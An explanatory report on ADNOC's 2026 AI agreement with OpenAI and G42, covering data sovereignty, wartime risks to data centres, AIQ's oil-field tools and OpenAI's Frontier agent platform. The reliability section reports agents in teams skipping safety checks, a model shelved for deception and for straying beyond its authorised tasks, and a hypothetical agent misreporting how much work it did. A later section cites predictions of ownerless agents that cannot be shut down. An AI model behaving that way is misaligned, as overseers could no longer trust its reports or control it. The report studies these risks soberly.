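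Storing data in the UAE gives only limited protection from American law. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a valid legal order can demand data that an American company controls, even if the company stores it abroad. The better defence is for OpenAI to hold as little data as possible. In 2025, an American court hearing The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would normally have deleted. The order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise customers, or API customers for whom OpenAI retained no data.

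Customers can encrypt their stored content with their own keys, but this helps less than it might because OpenAI supports only the key services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are American companies subject to the same law. A customer that uses another service has to copy its keys to one of these three.

Computers inside the UAE would not keep working for ADNOC if OpenAI stopped the service, whether by choice or on Washington's orders. In a similar case in July 2025, Microsoft suspended email and other services to the Indian oil refiner Nayara Energy after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara is part-owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft. Microsoft suspended the services although Nayara had paid for its licences and was operating legally in India. It restored them within days, after Nayara had gone to court in Delhi.

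A cut-off in Abu Dhabi seems unlikely while the UAE is a close American partner and a large investor in American AI. ADNOC could still prepare for one by keeping a second system ready. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute publishes the weights of its Falcon models, so ADNOC could run them on its own processors. But the Falcon models are less capable than OpenAI's best, and engineers would have to rebuild and retest any agents designed around GPT models.

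### Iran's attacks and the new plan for the campus

The war with Iran made physical attacks on data centres a practical concern. In March 2026, Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The Straits Times reported that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted six months later.

In April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target. It included a map of the supposed location, captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". Two of Reuters' sources said the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and had come under attack. Reuters did not mention any damage to Stargate.

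By September the UAE was quietly revising its plans, according to six people who spoke to Reuters. Construction of the first phase would continue, with some added protection against air attack. The rest of the 5 gigawatts would probably go to several sites around the country instead of a single campus. Officials were considering underground buildings, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. The redesign also included interceptors for drones and missiles, and probably blast-resistant concrete and spare power and cooling systems. Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a final plan, or what the changes would cost.

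G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that the project's details were "subject to continuous review". OpenAI said it was making good progress with the UAE. Neither company confirmed or denied the new plan.

Spreading the computers out makes sense for inference, because each site can answer requests separately and one strike would stop only some of the sites. It is less convenient for training a very large model, which works best when thousands of chips are close together. It also gives the UAE more sites to defend and connect to the power grid.

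Keeping inference in the country makes service harder to restore after a wartime attack. A cloud company that loses a data centre can normally move the work to another country, but not for a customer that insists on UAE processing. If an attack disabled OpenAI's computers in the UAE, ADNOC and the government would have to wait for repairs or let their data go abroad. They could agree in advance which work may move in an emergency, but they have not announced any such arrangement.

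## How ADNOC used AI before the OpenAI agreement

ADNOC had used AI for years before it signed with OpenAI, and one of its systems already ran on OpenAI's models. Much of the work came from AIQ, a joint venture ADNOC set up with G42 in 2020, which makes software for studying reservoirs, controlling wells and predicting equipment failures. ADNOC says it aims to be the world's "most AI-enabled energy company", a phrase Al Jaber used in November 2024 in Digital Refining's *ADNOC and AIQ developing first-of-a-kind agentic AI solution to transform energy worldwide*. ADNOC has not said how it would measure progress towards this aim.

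### AIQ's owners and customers

ADNOC is both AIQ's largest customer and a shareholder (Warner, 2026, *AI firm AIQ pilots new tools for oil patch*). Presight took a majority stake in AIQ in 2024 through a share swap that valued AIQ at more than $1.4 billion, according to Zawya's *Abu Dhabi-listed Presight takes majority stake in ADNOC-G42 venture AIQ*. No outside buyer paid that price, so it is weak evidence of what AIQ is worth.

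AIQ's close relationship with ADNOC gives it data that few software companies can get. Its chief executive, Dennis Jol, said it had trained models on 70 years of ADNOC data, according to Semafor's *AI energy firm born out of ADNOC and G42 eyes US* (2026). But ADNOC profits if AIQ sells its products elsewhere, so ADNOC's praise for them is partly advertising.

Contract renewals by foreign oil companies that paid for AIQ's tools would be better evidence that the tools work. Jol told Semafor that the United States was his first target, followed by places such as the North Sea and Canada. In August 2026, AIQ was advancing pilots in three new foreign markets, according to Presight (2026).

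### ENERGYai, the first agent system

ADNOC and AIQ launched ENERGYai at ADIPEC in November 2024. They had developed it with G42 and Microsoft and planned to use AI agents across ADNOC's "entire value chain", from exploration to sales, according to Gas Processing News' *ADNOC, AIQ developing first-of-a-kind agentic AI solution for global energy transformation* (2024). JPT reported that ENERGYai uses OpenAI's models and Microsoft's Azure cloud.

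One of its main tasks is interpreting seismic surveys. In a survey, crews send sound waves into the ground and record the echoes from the rock below. Computers turn the echoes into a three-dimensional image. Geologists can then spend months tracing the layers of rock, and the faults that break them, to work out where oil might have collected.

ENERGYai is meant to do much of the tracing. It uses the seismic image and measurements from existing wells to suggest where the layers and faults run. Engineers can ask it questions in ordinary language, according to Oil Review Middle East's *ADNOC, AIQ launch proof of concept trial of ENERGYai*. A geologist still has to check the result before anyone uses it to choose a drilling site, because a fault mapped incorrectly can lead to an expensive well in the wrong place.

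EnterpriseAM's *Adnoc partners with its JV AIQ to deploy AI across its operations* (2025) reports that the aim was to cut seismic surveys from months to days. This presumably refers to analysing the data, since software does little to speed up the crews who collect it.

AIQ first tested ENERGYai in a 90-day trial, using a 70-billion-parameter language model and data from more than 15% of ADNOC's wells, according to JPT. ADNOC called the results "extremely promising" and said the system had also found errors in its data and put records into standard formats. This data cleanup may be one of the more useful results, because any later agents at ADNOC, including OpenAI's, will also need clean records.

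In March 2025 ADNOC gave AIQ a three-year contract worth $340 million, or about $113 million a year, to use ENERGYai in exploration and production. This is one of the few prices ADNOC has published for an AI system. The first version ready for wide use was due in mid-2025. In its review of that year, ADNOC said it had started to deploy ENERGYai across its value chain, but did not say how many fields or employees were using it.

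### Well control, reservoir models and maintenance

RoboWell, another AIQ product, can change how a well runs without waiting for an engineer. Many oil wells need "gas lift", in which the operator injects gas into the well to lighten the column of oil so it rises more easily. Too little gas reduces production, while too much wastes gas and can hold the oil back.

RoboWell reads measurements such as pressure, temperature and flow, works out better settings for the well and applies them. Engineers set the limits, watch the results and step in if something looks wrong. RoboWell is more autonomous than a system that only gives advice, but its task is much narrower than the ones ADNOC has in mind for OpenAI's agents.

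ADNOC installed RoboWell on ten wells at Nasr, an offshore field, and scheduled it for more than 300 others, according to JPT. AIQ's chief executive at the time, Chris Cooper, said RoboWell had achieved "up to 30% optimization in gas lift consumption" and up to 5% better operating efficiency. These are best-case figures, and the averages might be far lower.

AIQ also sells AR360, which models reservoirs, according to Energy Connects' *World's first large-scale agentic AI success to spur further innovation for AIQ*. Another of its tools models the rock underground to help decide which wells to pump and which to turn off. Jol compared this to how Uber assigns drivers. Choosing between wells became urgent in 2026, when the closure of the Strait of Hormuz forced ADNOC to cut production. Jol told Warner that AIQ had gone from a nice-to-have before the war to a source of crucial real-time information,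 but he gave no figures.

ADNOC uses a system called Neuron 5 to help maintain machines such as pumps, compressors and turbines. Sensors record vibration, temperature and pressure, and the system learns the normal range for each machine. When readings move outside that range, it warns engineers of a possible failure. They inspect the machine and decide whether to repair it immediately or at the next planned shutdown. False alarms waste engineers' time, and too many lead them to ignore the warnings.

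Pipes and tanks have few moving parts to monitor, so managing their corrosion needs a different approach. In November 2025, AIQ signed a multi-year agreement with Gecko Robotics, an American company whose robots climb equipment and measure its wall thickness. AIQ will use Gecko's Cantilever software across the assets of ADNOC Gas, an ADNOC subsidiary, according to Inspectioneering's *ADNOC and Gecko Robotics sign three deals* (2025).

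AIQ's other products include cameras that check whether workers are wearing safety equipment and automatic controls that shut down machines to prevent accidents. AIQ also uses predictive maintenance to reduce idle time at drilling sites, Semafor reported.

### The results that ADNOC reported

| Date | Reported result | Who reported it | What an outsider would need in order to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
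| 2024 | AI produced $500 million of value in 2023 | ADNOC | The split between cash savings, extra output and costs avoided |
| 2024 | AI avoided up to 1 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2022 and 2023 | ADNOC | An estimate of emissions without AI |
| November 2025 | More than 200 uses of AI were helping to halve unplanned shutdowns | Al Jaber | The sites, the period and the earlier number of shutdowns |
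| November 2025 | Productivity gains of more than 70,000 hours a month | ADNOC and Microsoft | The method for estimating the hours |
| June 2026 | Some projects took hours instead of weeks | AIQ | Which projects, and how much checking people did afterwards |

Every figure comes from ADNOC or a company that sells to it, and none came with an outside audit. The figures may still be roughly right, because predictive maintenance is an established technology and ADNOC has so many machines that even small improvements would be worth a lot of money.

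The $500 million for 2023 is believable, since it comes to about 40 cents a barrel at an output of 3.4 million barrels a day. The emissions figure averages half a million tonnes a year, about 2% of the 24 million tonnes ADNOC reported for its own operations in 2022.

Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi’s Adnoc Uses AI to Reduce Unplanned Shutdowns by Half* (2025) reported Al Jaber's statement at ADIPEC that AI had halved unplanned shutdowns. This would be the most impressive result if it covered the whole company. But ADNOC had given the same figure for Neuron 5 in 2024, so he may have been repeating a result from the sites that had Neuron 5.

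The estimate of hours saved comes from a Computer Weekly article about Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. More than 40,000 ADNOC employees had completed AI training. If all of them used Copilot, each saved about an hour and three quarters a month. Companies usually estimate such savings by asking employees or by assuming that each task takes a certain number of minutes less, and neither method shows whether people did anything useful with the time.

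Al Jaber said ADNOC had "more than 200" AI uses, and seven months later, in June 2026, Jol gave the number as 200. Either ADNOC added few uses in between, or the two men were counting different things. A camera that checks for helmets and a system that runs hundreds of wells could each count as one use.

### Other oil companies and the claim to be first

Other oil companies had reported similar work by 2026, some of them before ADNOC. Shell was using AI to monitor more than 10,000 pieces of equipment by 2022. In 2023 it announced a project with the American company SparkCognition to cut part of its offshore exploration from nine months to less than nine days. ADNOC later set a similar aim for ENERGYai.

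Saudi Aramco announced its own 250-billion-parameter model in 2024. Its chief executive has estimated that digital technology brought the company about $6 billion in benefits in 2023 and 2024, around half of it from AI. Aramco produces roughly three times as much oil as ADNOC, so its AI gains were similar to ADNOC's relative to its size.

The Norwegian company Equinor said that AI saved it $130 million in 2025. It gave more detail than ADNOC did, including $12 million from a plan for the Johan Sverdrup field that its experts had not considered. The figures are not a sound basis for ranking the three companies, because each did its own accounting and "value" is a looser term than "savings". They do show that ADNOC was one of several leaders.

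ADNOC has claimed several firsts in AI. The National's *Adnoc signs Microsoft deal to co-develop and deploy AI agents* (2025) reports that it was the first energy company to give generative AI to its whole organisation, through Copilot in November 2023. By late 2024 many of the largest oil companies had also adopted generative AI, often through Copilot, according to JPT's *In Abu Dhabi, the Oil and Gas Industry Gets a Glimpse*. A year after the Copilot launch, ADNOC and AIQ called ENERGYai the world's first agent system of its kind.

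ADNOC was already using OpenAI's models before the agreement, since ENERGYai had used them from the start. A 2025 report by ADNOC and Microsoft found that one in five energy companies was already using AI agents, according to The National, so the agreement cannot make ADNOC the first to use them.

ADNOC may well be the first energy company to sign up publicly for the OpenAI Frontier platform. OpenAI named no energy companies among Frontier's customers when it launched the platform. The launch announcement did mention an unnamed large energy producer where agents had helped raise output by up to 5%. OpenAI did not make clear whether those agents ran on Frontier, and the producer could have been ADNOC.

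Stanciuc wrote that ADNOC "will become" the first energy company to use Frontier, but a competitor that signed after ADNOC could still have agents at work sooner. The claim is also about only one supplier's nine-month-old product, so it is little evidence of how well ADNOC uses AI.

### What the OpenAI agreement was meant to add

Al Jaber said the new agreement's purpose was "connecting intelligence across our entire business". Most of ADNOC's 200 or so uses of AI are for a single job. RoboWell, for example, can improve a well's output, but it does not determine whether a refinery needs that oil or what a trader could sell it for. Linking such decisions was a popular idea at the time. Waters wrote in *From AI ambition to industrial-scale deployment at ADIPEC 2026* that a key message of the event was that AI's value lies in changing the whole business rather than in isolated pilots.

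But ADNOC already had other plans to fill this gap. ENERGYai was supposed to deploy agents across the whole company. In November 2025, a year before the OpenAI signing, ADNOC and Microsoft agreed to jointly develop agents and use them throughout ADNOC's operations. AIQ then prepared a third system, Genesis, which runs agents in oil production and later stages such as refining.

AIQ planned to unveil Genesis at ADIPEC 2026, where ADNOC signed with OpenAI. AIQ said some customers were already using the system, according to Sky News Arabia's *"AIQ" تستعد لإطلاق أول نظام تشغيل ذكي لقطاع الطاقة خلال "أديبك 2026"* (2026). Warner reported that one selling point of Genesis is that it does not depend on any single model provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. ADNOC was therefore signing up for OpenAI's agent platform while AIQ, which it half owns, was selling a way to avoid relying on a single provider.

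ADNOC has not explained how OpenAI's agents will work with its existing AI tools, and AIQ is not a named party to the OpenAI agreement. The agents will probably use the specialised tools rather than replace them. A language model is a poor replacement for software that adjusts gas injection or monitors a compressor, but an agent could get a forecast from such software and use it in a larger plan. In that case ADNOC would keep RoboWell and Neuron 5, and its past spending on them would make the new agents more useful.

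ENERGYai and Genesis overlap much more with OpenAI Frontier, because all three are meant to run agents. ADNOC may want them to compete, or it may want OpenAI's engineers and newest models without waiting for Microsoft or AIQ to build them into a product. It could also pay twice for similar work. The ENERGYai contract should run until about March 2028, and ADNOC's decision on renewing it will be a good sign of which system its engineers prefer.

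## OpenAI Frontier, the agent platform launched in February 2026

OpenAI launched Frontier, its platform for building and managing AI agents, to a limited set of customers on 5 February 2026. Frontier is meant for large organisations whose agents come from several suppliers and can each reach only part of the organisation's data. ADNOC fits this description well, since it already has ENERGYai and plans to develop more agents with Microsoft.

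OpenAI also had commercial reasons for the launch. Its rivals were gaining ground with business customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches platform to manage AI agents* (2026). Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches OpenAI Frontier, aims to be AI agent orchestrator* described the product on its own as "yet another agent builder and control tower tool", but considered it critical for OpenAI, which needed to sell more than language models. Microsoft, Google and Salesforce already offered ways to manage agents, so ADNOC had alternatives.

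### How Frontier works

Frontier is software with four main parts, and the customer has work to do on each. In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2026) describes customers as employers who "hire" AI coworkers, show them how the business works and give them feedback.

| Part | What it does | What the customer has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Business context | Connects databases and applications, and gives all agents the same account of what the data mean | Access to the data, and agreed definitions |
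| Agent execution | Lets agents work with files, run code and use other programs | The programs, and a place to run them |
| Evaluation | Measures how well agents do their tasks | Examples of good work, and people to judge results |
| Identity and permissions | Limits what each agent can see and do, and records its actions | Rules on which agent may do what |

OpenAI calls the first part a "semantic layer for the enterprise". Agents need one because a company may use the same word in several ways. At an oil company, "production" can mean everything that comes out of a well, the oil left after removing water and gas, or the barrels the company sells. If a planning agent uses one meaning and a trading agent another, their combined plan will be wrong even if each calculates correctly. Frontier can store the agreed meaning, but ADNOC's staff have to agree on it first, which may take longer than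 installing the software.

Frontier's agents can run on the customer's own machines, in its cloud or on OpenAI's computers. ADNOC could therefore keep the software around the model on G42's computers and call OpenAI's models through the UAE inference service. The agents can also operate business software such as Salesforce and Workday (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI announces Frontier, an AI agent platform for enterprises*). They store "memories" of earlier work to use in later tasks.

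Each agent has its own identity, much like an employee's login. The same system controls access for employees and agents, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Frontier gives AI agents employee-like identities, shared context, and enterprise permissions*. A company can then see which agent opened a file and block one agent without stopping the others.

Frontier also accepts agents that the customer or another supplier built. According to B.T., ADNOC's press release presents the OpenAI platform as a supplement to ENERGYai, one of ADNOC's existing systems, so ADNOC may connect the two instead of choosing between them.

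### One request from start to finish

The launch announcement describes, as one case, a company whose engineers spent nearly half their time finding out why hardware tests had failed. OpenAI did not publish a full record of how its agents handled a failure, but its description of the platform suggests roughly the following.

If an engineer asks an agent why a test failed, Frontier checks the agent's identity and gives it access only to what the task requires, such as the test log, the design documents and the code. The agent might have permission to read the code but not to change it.

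The agent uses the business context to find the right records. The model reads the log, suggests possible causes and looks for evidence of each, perhaps by rerunning part of the code. Several agents can share the work, with one studying the log while another searches for similar failures. Frontier records what they do.

The agent then reports the most likely cause and recommends a next step. The engineer can accept or reject the answer and explain why. A picture of the platform in DeepLearning.AI's *Management for Agents* shows task ratings and a typed note of approval. Frontier uses such feedback to show what is working, and the agent can remember the case. An engineer who approves a wrong diagnosis may therefore lead the agent to repeat the mistake in later cases.

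According to OpenAI, finding the cause of a failed test used to take about four hours and now takes a few minutes. The company also cites millions of failed tests and thousands of hours a year spent investigating them. These figures are consistent only if engineers investigated a small fraction of the failures, since a million investigations at four hours each would take four million hours. OpenAI also gave no error rate, which matters because an engineer who spends a day acting on a wrong diagnosis loses more time than the agent saved.

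### Early customers and results

The first companies to adopt Frontier included HP, Intuit, Oracle, State Farm, Thermo Fisher and Uber. BBVA, Cisco and T-Mobile had tried its approach before the launch. Oracle and Cisco are also partners in Stargate UAE, which gives them other reasons to support OpenAI's products.

In June, almost five months after the launch, HP extended Frontier to customer service, software development, employee workflows and internal operations, according to *HP Deploys OpenAI Frontier Enterprise AI Platform Across Global Operations* (Abdullahi, 2026). A customer that expands its use of a product has probably found it useful, so HP's decision is better evidence that Frontier is useful than praise on launch day.

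The measured results are weaker evidence for the platform. In its announcement, OpenAI mentions a manufacturer that cut a production-planning task from six weeks to one day, and an investment company whose salespeople gained over 90% more time with customers. OpenAI names neither company, and both results came from agents in use before Frontier launched. The results suggest that OpenAI's models can be valuable in a large business, but they can't show how much of the value comes from Frontier.

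The same applies to the unnamed energy producer whose output rose by up to 5%. OpenAI put the extra revenue at over $1 billion. At $70 a barrel, a 5% increase on ADNOC's output of 3.4 million barrels a day would be worth about $4 billion a year, so the producer was probably smaller than ADNOC, or the gain covered only some of a larger company's fields.

By November 2026, OpenAI's product page for Frontier was advertising "billion-dollar impact", again without naming the customers. One example is a manufacturer that used AI to "optimize" more than $1 billion of capital spending. That figure is the size of the budget, and the saving could be far smaller. The energy industry example, about predicting natural disasters and limiting the damage, sounds more like an electricity company than an oil producer. If that customer was already using Frontier when ADNOC signed, ADNOC was not the first energy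 company on the platform, but the page states only that these customers are using AI.

### How the models and the product changed by November

When Frontier launched, OpenAI's main general model was GPT-5.2. In September the company released GPT-6 Astra, which can use browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs much as a person does, according to Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*. Developers therefore no longer have to build a separate connection for every program an agent uses.

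An agent that can use a program through its screen could save an oil company a lot of work, because engineers often depend on old specialist programs that were never designed to exchange data with an AI system. It also makes permissions harder to set. A company can list the commands an agent may send to a database, but an agent working through the screen may be able to press every button an employee could. ADNOC may have to wait for this ability, because in late November OpenAI's standard UAE service still offered nothing newer than the GPT-5.6 models.

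OpenAI released several related products in the same months. In July, it released one that helps companies use voice and chat agents for customer support and sales calls, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unveils Product to Hone AI Voice and Chat Agents* (2026). In September, OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) announced a service for agents that work for days and pass parts of a task to "subagents". At the end of that month, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) announced agents that take on continuing responsibilities.

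An agent that monitors the oil market every day is closer to what ADNOC plans than one that answers a question and stops. It is also harder to supervise, because there is no finished piece of work to check.

The November page describes Frontier in more detail than OpenAI did in February. It mentions agents working in parallel, access limited to "exactly what each task requires", and detailed logs of the agents' actions. In February, OpenAI had promised explicit permissions in more general terms.

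### The engineers and consultants who install it

OpenAI supplies engineers along with the Frontier software. These "forward deployed engineers" work inside the customer's teams to build the first agents, connect them to the customer's systems and design the controls. They are also supposed to leave behind methods that the customer's staff can use and extend. By November these engineers came from a business called The OpenAI Deployment Company.

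The engineers tell OpenAI's researchers what the models do badly, so that OpenAI can improve them. ADNOC would benefit from better models, but so would its competitors. Even if OpenAI promised not to train models on ADNOC's files, its engineers could still learn how a large oil company plans its fields and use that knowledge for their next customer. ADNOC could restrict such use in its contract.

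Consulting firms do much of the remaining work of helping customers adopt Frontier. In February 2026 OpenAI formed partnerships for this with McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group, Accenture and Capgemini. McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group mainly advise on strategy and on reorganising work, while Accenture and Capgemini also connect the systems. None of the four has a published role at ADNOC.

Inception42, which has a consulting business and is a party to the ADNOC agreement, will probably do this job in Abu Dhabi. A local firm can stay after OpenAI's engineers have left. But if ADNOC's staff cannot change an agent without Inception42's help, ADNOC will depend on two suppliers instead of one.

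### "Frontier" or "frontier technology"

Accounts of the ADNOC agreement disagree on whether ADNOC will use the Frontier platform or "OpenAI's frontier technology", the phrase in the official statement. ADNOC used almost the same phrase in a post on X, according to Webindia123's *ADNOC signs landmark partnership with OpenAI and G42* (2026). Later in the post, ADNOC wrote that "the platform will support our experts", although it had not mentioned a platform before.

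Al Jaber said ADNOC would be the first energy company in the world to deploy "OpenAI Frontier", according to an AFP report published by Noovo Info, *La compagnie pétrolière des Émirats arabes unis annonce un partenariat avec OpenAI* (2026). TradeArabia's *ADNOC partners with OpenAI, G42 to advance AI across energy operations* (2026) also names Frontier and says ADNOC will use it to connect and coordinate agents.

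Translation may explain some of the confusion. Arabic has no capital letters, and "frontier" is easily translated as "advanced". The headline of Sky News Arabia's *أدنوك توقّع اتفاقية شراكة نوعية مع أوبن إيه آي وجي42* (2026) says that ADNOC will be the first energy company to apply "advanced artificial intelligence" technology, which cannot be literally true. The article's summary describes OpenAI's advanced platform for linking agents and coordinating their work.

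The evidence suggests that ADNOC will use the Frontier platform. Al Jaber named it, and the Arabic summary, though vaguer, describes what it does. These accounts all come from ADNOC, but as the customer, ADNOC should know what it has bought. "Frontier technology" may still be a useful phrase for the whole agreement, which also includes OpenAI's models and, Stanciuc reports, cybersecurity work.

### How reliable the agents are

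*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced a benchmark that gives a rough idea of how often agents can finish a whole job. It tests agents on real freelance projects, many in fields such as design, video and architecture, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent in October 2025 succeeded 2.5% of the time. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported benchmark scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

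Progress that year was very fast, but GPT-6 Astra still fell short on about four projects in five. ADNOC's agents may do better because they will repeat a smaller range of tasks, with data and tools prepared for them. If the agents are connected, however, each one may work from the previous one's mistakes. If five agents in a row each do their part correctly 90% of the time, and nobody catches the mistakes, the final result is right only about 59% of the time.

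Frontier includes evaluation tools that a company can use to measure how well agents do its work. This is easy for a task such as reading invoices, where someone can look up the right answer. It is much harder for planning an oil field, because ADNOC may need years of production to find out whether a plan was good. Until then, it could test agents on old fields whose results it already knows, or ask its engineers to judge the plans.

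In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) found that teams of agents could act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team checked less and more often ignored a problem or passed it on.

This could easily happen at an oil company. Suppose a faulty sensor makes a well look more productive than it is. The agent that forecasts output might leave the reading for a maintenance agent to check, and a trading agent might rely on the forecast as if both had checked the reading. ADNOC says its experts will oversee major decisions, but no single step in this example looks like one. An expert might see only the final trading plan, not the faulty reading several steps earlier.

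Srinivasan and colleagues found that naming one agent as safety lead reliably helped, as did having a coordinating agent publish a safety specification for the team. Letting the agents talk in a group chat or criticise each other's work did not reliably help. ADNOC could adopt both of the effective measures with little effort.

Neither OpenAI's launch announcement nor its November product page mentions these remedies. Frontier's logs and separate identities for agents would help ADNOC find out afterwards which agent had skipped a check, but they wouldn't stop an agent from skipping one. Its evaluation feature could even make things worse if managers rated agents only on speed and finished work, since an agent that stops to report a problem would score badly.

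OpenAI's own tests show that a newer model can also be less trustworthy. In September 2026 the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

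The decision gives customers some reassurance, because OpenAI found the problem and accepted a delay. It also means customers can't assume the next model will be safer than the last. In a company with many connected agents, replacing the model could change the behaviour of all of them on the same day.

Frontier's permissions offer good protection against an agent that goes beyond its task, provided that software outside the model enforces them. An agent without access to a database then cannot open it, even if it tries. Permissions offer less protection against deception within an authorised task. For example, an agent might report that it had run ten simulations when it had run only two. The logs should show the true number, but a person or another program has to compare them with the report.

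ADNOC can reduce the risk by testing each new model on old cases and moving a few agents to it first. New models reach the UAE later, which may help because customers elsewhere will have had time to find the models' faults.

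## What Sam Altman said at ADIPEC on 2 November 2026

Just after the signing of the ADNOC agreement, Sam Altman gave a speech at ADIPEC's opening ceremony and talked on stage with Mina Al-Oraibi, editor-in-chief of The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper. He spoke mainly about the energy AI needs, what AI could do for energy production, human control of AI, and the UAE's enthusiasm for the technology.

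IT Business Net's *What Abu Dhabi Heard When Sam Altman Said One Word About Energy* (2026), a newswire commentary, quotes several of Altman's remarks in English, partly from the trade publication Energy Connects. Al Bayan published a longer account in Arabic. Remarks that appear only in Al Bayan have been translated from English into Arabic and back, so they are more reliable for his meaning than for his exact words.

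### Energy as the limit on AI

According to IT Business Net, Altman answered "Energy" when asked to name the one challenge he faces. He said OpenAI could make AI cheaper in almost every other way, for example with more efficient models and robots that assemble server racks. But he said "atoms are still atoms", and he expected the physical world that powers AI to be "the very dominant factor" in its cost and abundance.

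Altman had made a similar point before, though it was also a convenient one to make at an oil conference. In October 2025, he and the economist Tyler Cowen discussed why energy was the binding constraint on building chips (Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, 2025).

Greater efficiency may not solve the problem. Altman said each query needs less energy than before, but lower costs encourage people to use AI more, according to Emarat Al Youm, citing the state news agency. In an example reported by Al Bayan, he said the heaviest user inside OpenAI six years ago used about 100,000 tokens a month, while today's heaviest user uses about 500 billion. A token is a piece of text, usually a little shorter than a word. Today's figure is 5 million times as high and works out to nearly 200,000 tokens every second, so nearly all of them must come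 from automated work rather than a person typing.

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to International Energy Agency figures quoted by IT Business Net. The agency expects their use to reach about 950 terawatt-hours by 2030, or around 3% of global electricity demand. That share is modest, but a large data centre needs a lot of power in one place, and new power stations and grid connections take years to build.

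ADNOC can help with this less than the ADIPEC setting suggested, since its main product is crude oil, which supplies very little of the world's electricity. Its gas is more useful to OpenAI because gas-fired power stations produce much of the UAE's electricity.

### What AI could do for energy

Altman also argued that AI could increase the supply of energy. According to Al Bayan, he said the AI industry had talked for years about what it needed from energy companies, and it was time to help them in return. The aim was a net increase in the world's energy supply, beyond what data centres need. He said models had become able to make a real difference to energy only in the past few months, and he mentioned new materials and better turbine designs.

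The International Energy Agency's figures partly support this. IT Business Net quotes the agency's estimate that existing uses of AI could save more than 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, about 3% of the world's final energy consumption. That equals about 3,600 terawatt-hours, nearly four times what data centres are expected to use in 2030.

The comparison is rough, because the savings include fuel and heat as well as electricity. They also depend on many companies and grid operators adopting the technology. If AI makes energy cheaper, people may use more of it, as Altman said they do when AI gets cheaper.

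As evidence that models had changed, Altman said OpenAI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Must Retain Control as OpenAI Expands UAE AI Deals* (2026). The problem, known as Navier–Stokes, concerns the equations that describe how fluids move. OpenAI used a system of about 10,000 agents and does not intend to claim the prize.

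Al Bayan's account of the speech also mentions 10,000 agents, which worked together for four days without a hierarchy or central management. They explored different approaches, shared what they found and chose their own tasks. The matching number suggests that Altman was describing the same project.

The result is impressive, but mathematicians can check a proof without building anything, while a new turbine material has to survive years of heat and stress and be manufactured at a reasonable price. Solving Navier–Stokes doesn't directly improve turbines either, since engineers already design them with approximate solutions to the equations. The ADNOC agreement is about planning fields, managing wells and trading, so his examples are weak evidence of what ADNOC will gain.

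According to Al Bayan, Altman called the wider change a "new renaissance". The Arabic word, *nahda*, can also mean a revival or an awakening, but "renaissance" is the natural translation because he was contrasting it with "industrial revolution", which he thought was accurate but too narrow. He said a person can sit down with an AI system, discuss all kinds of ideas and problems, and create new products.

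He gave no date or measure for testing this. The agreements signed that day fit the industrial comparison better, because they are mostly about making large organisations work faster.

### Human control with "no room for debate"

Altman said that human control of AI was a principle with "no room for debate". The phrase is in the headline of Gnana (2026), *‘No room for debate’ over human control of AI, says Sam Altman*, and Al Bayan's Arabic wording means nearly the same. According to Al Bayan, he said AI should serve people and not take over the power to make decisions. He also said AI companies had to show that they could prevent serious accidents and keep their systems in line with human values and goals.

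Altman had taken a similar position at the UN Security Council on 23 September, along with Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Both said humans must be at the centre of AI decisions, and they were open to some regulation but warned against too much (Combs, 2026). Earlier that month, Altman said he expected OpenAI to be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety" (Axios, 2026).

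People inside OpenAI have been less certain that humans will keep control. Axios also described a memo in which Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, predicts agents with no human owner, whose weights would not be in any one place where a person could shut them down. Ball was not endorsing this outcome. But if he is right, agreeing that humans should keep control won't be enough to ensure that they do.

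The principle also does not specify how much control people need. In the 10,000-agent project, OpenAI's staff presumably chose the problem and could check the answer, while the agents organised the work themselves. That much control is reasonable for a mathematical proof, because a mistake does no harm before someone finds it, but it would be too little for agents that can place orders or change equipment settings.

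The principle also leaves open which people should be in control. An engineer, a company's managers and a government may want different things from the same agent. In a state where one family oversees the oil company, its technology supplier and the government, which people are in control matters at least as much as whether humans or machines decide.

### Whether the UAE leads in AI adoption

Altman called the UAE "the most forward-looking country in the world for AI adoption", according to IT Business Net. He said this had consistently been true and that, going back to ChatGPT's launch, the country had "decided to go all in on AI". The Arabic reports differ slightly. Al Bayan says he called the UAE one of the most forward-looking countries in adopting AI. Emarat Al Youm has "the most" but omits "adoption", which broadens the claim to AI in general.

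The best-known evidence for the narrower claim comes from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), which reports that 70.1% of people in the UAE aged 15 to 64 used a generative AI product in the first quarter of 2026. Singapore was second with 63.4%, and Norway, Ireland and France followed with between 47% and 49%. Qatar was tenth with 41.8%, and the United States, home of the leading AI companies, was 21st.

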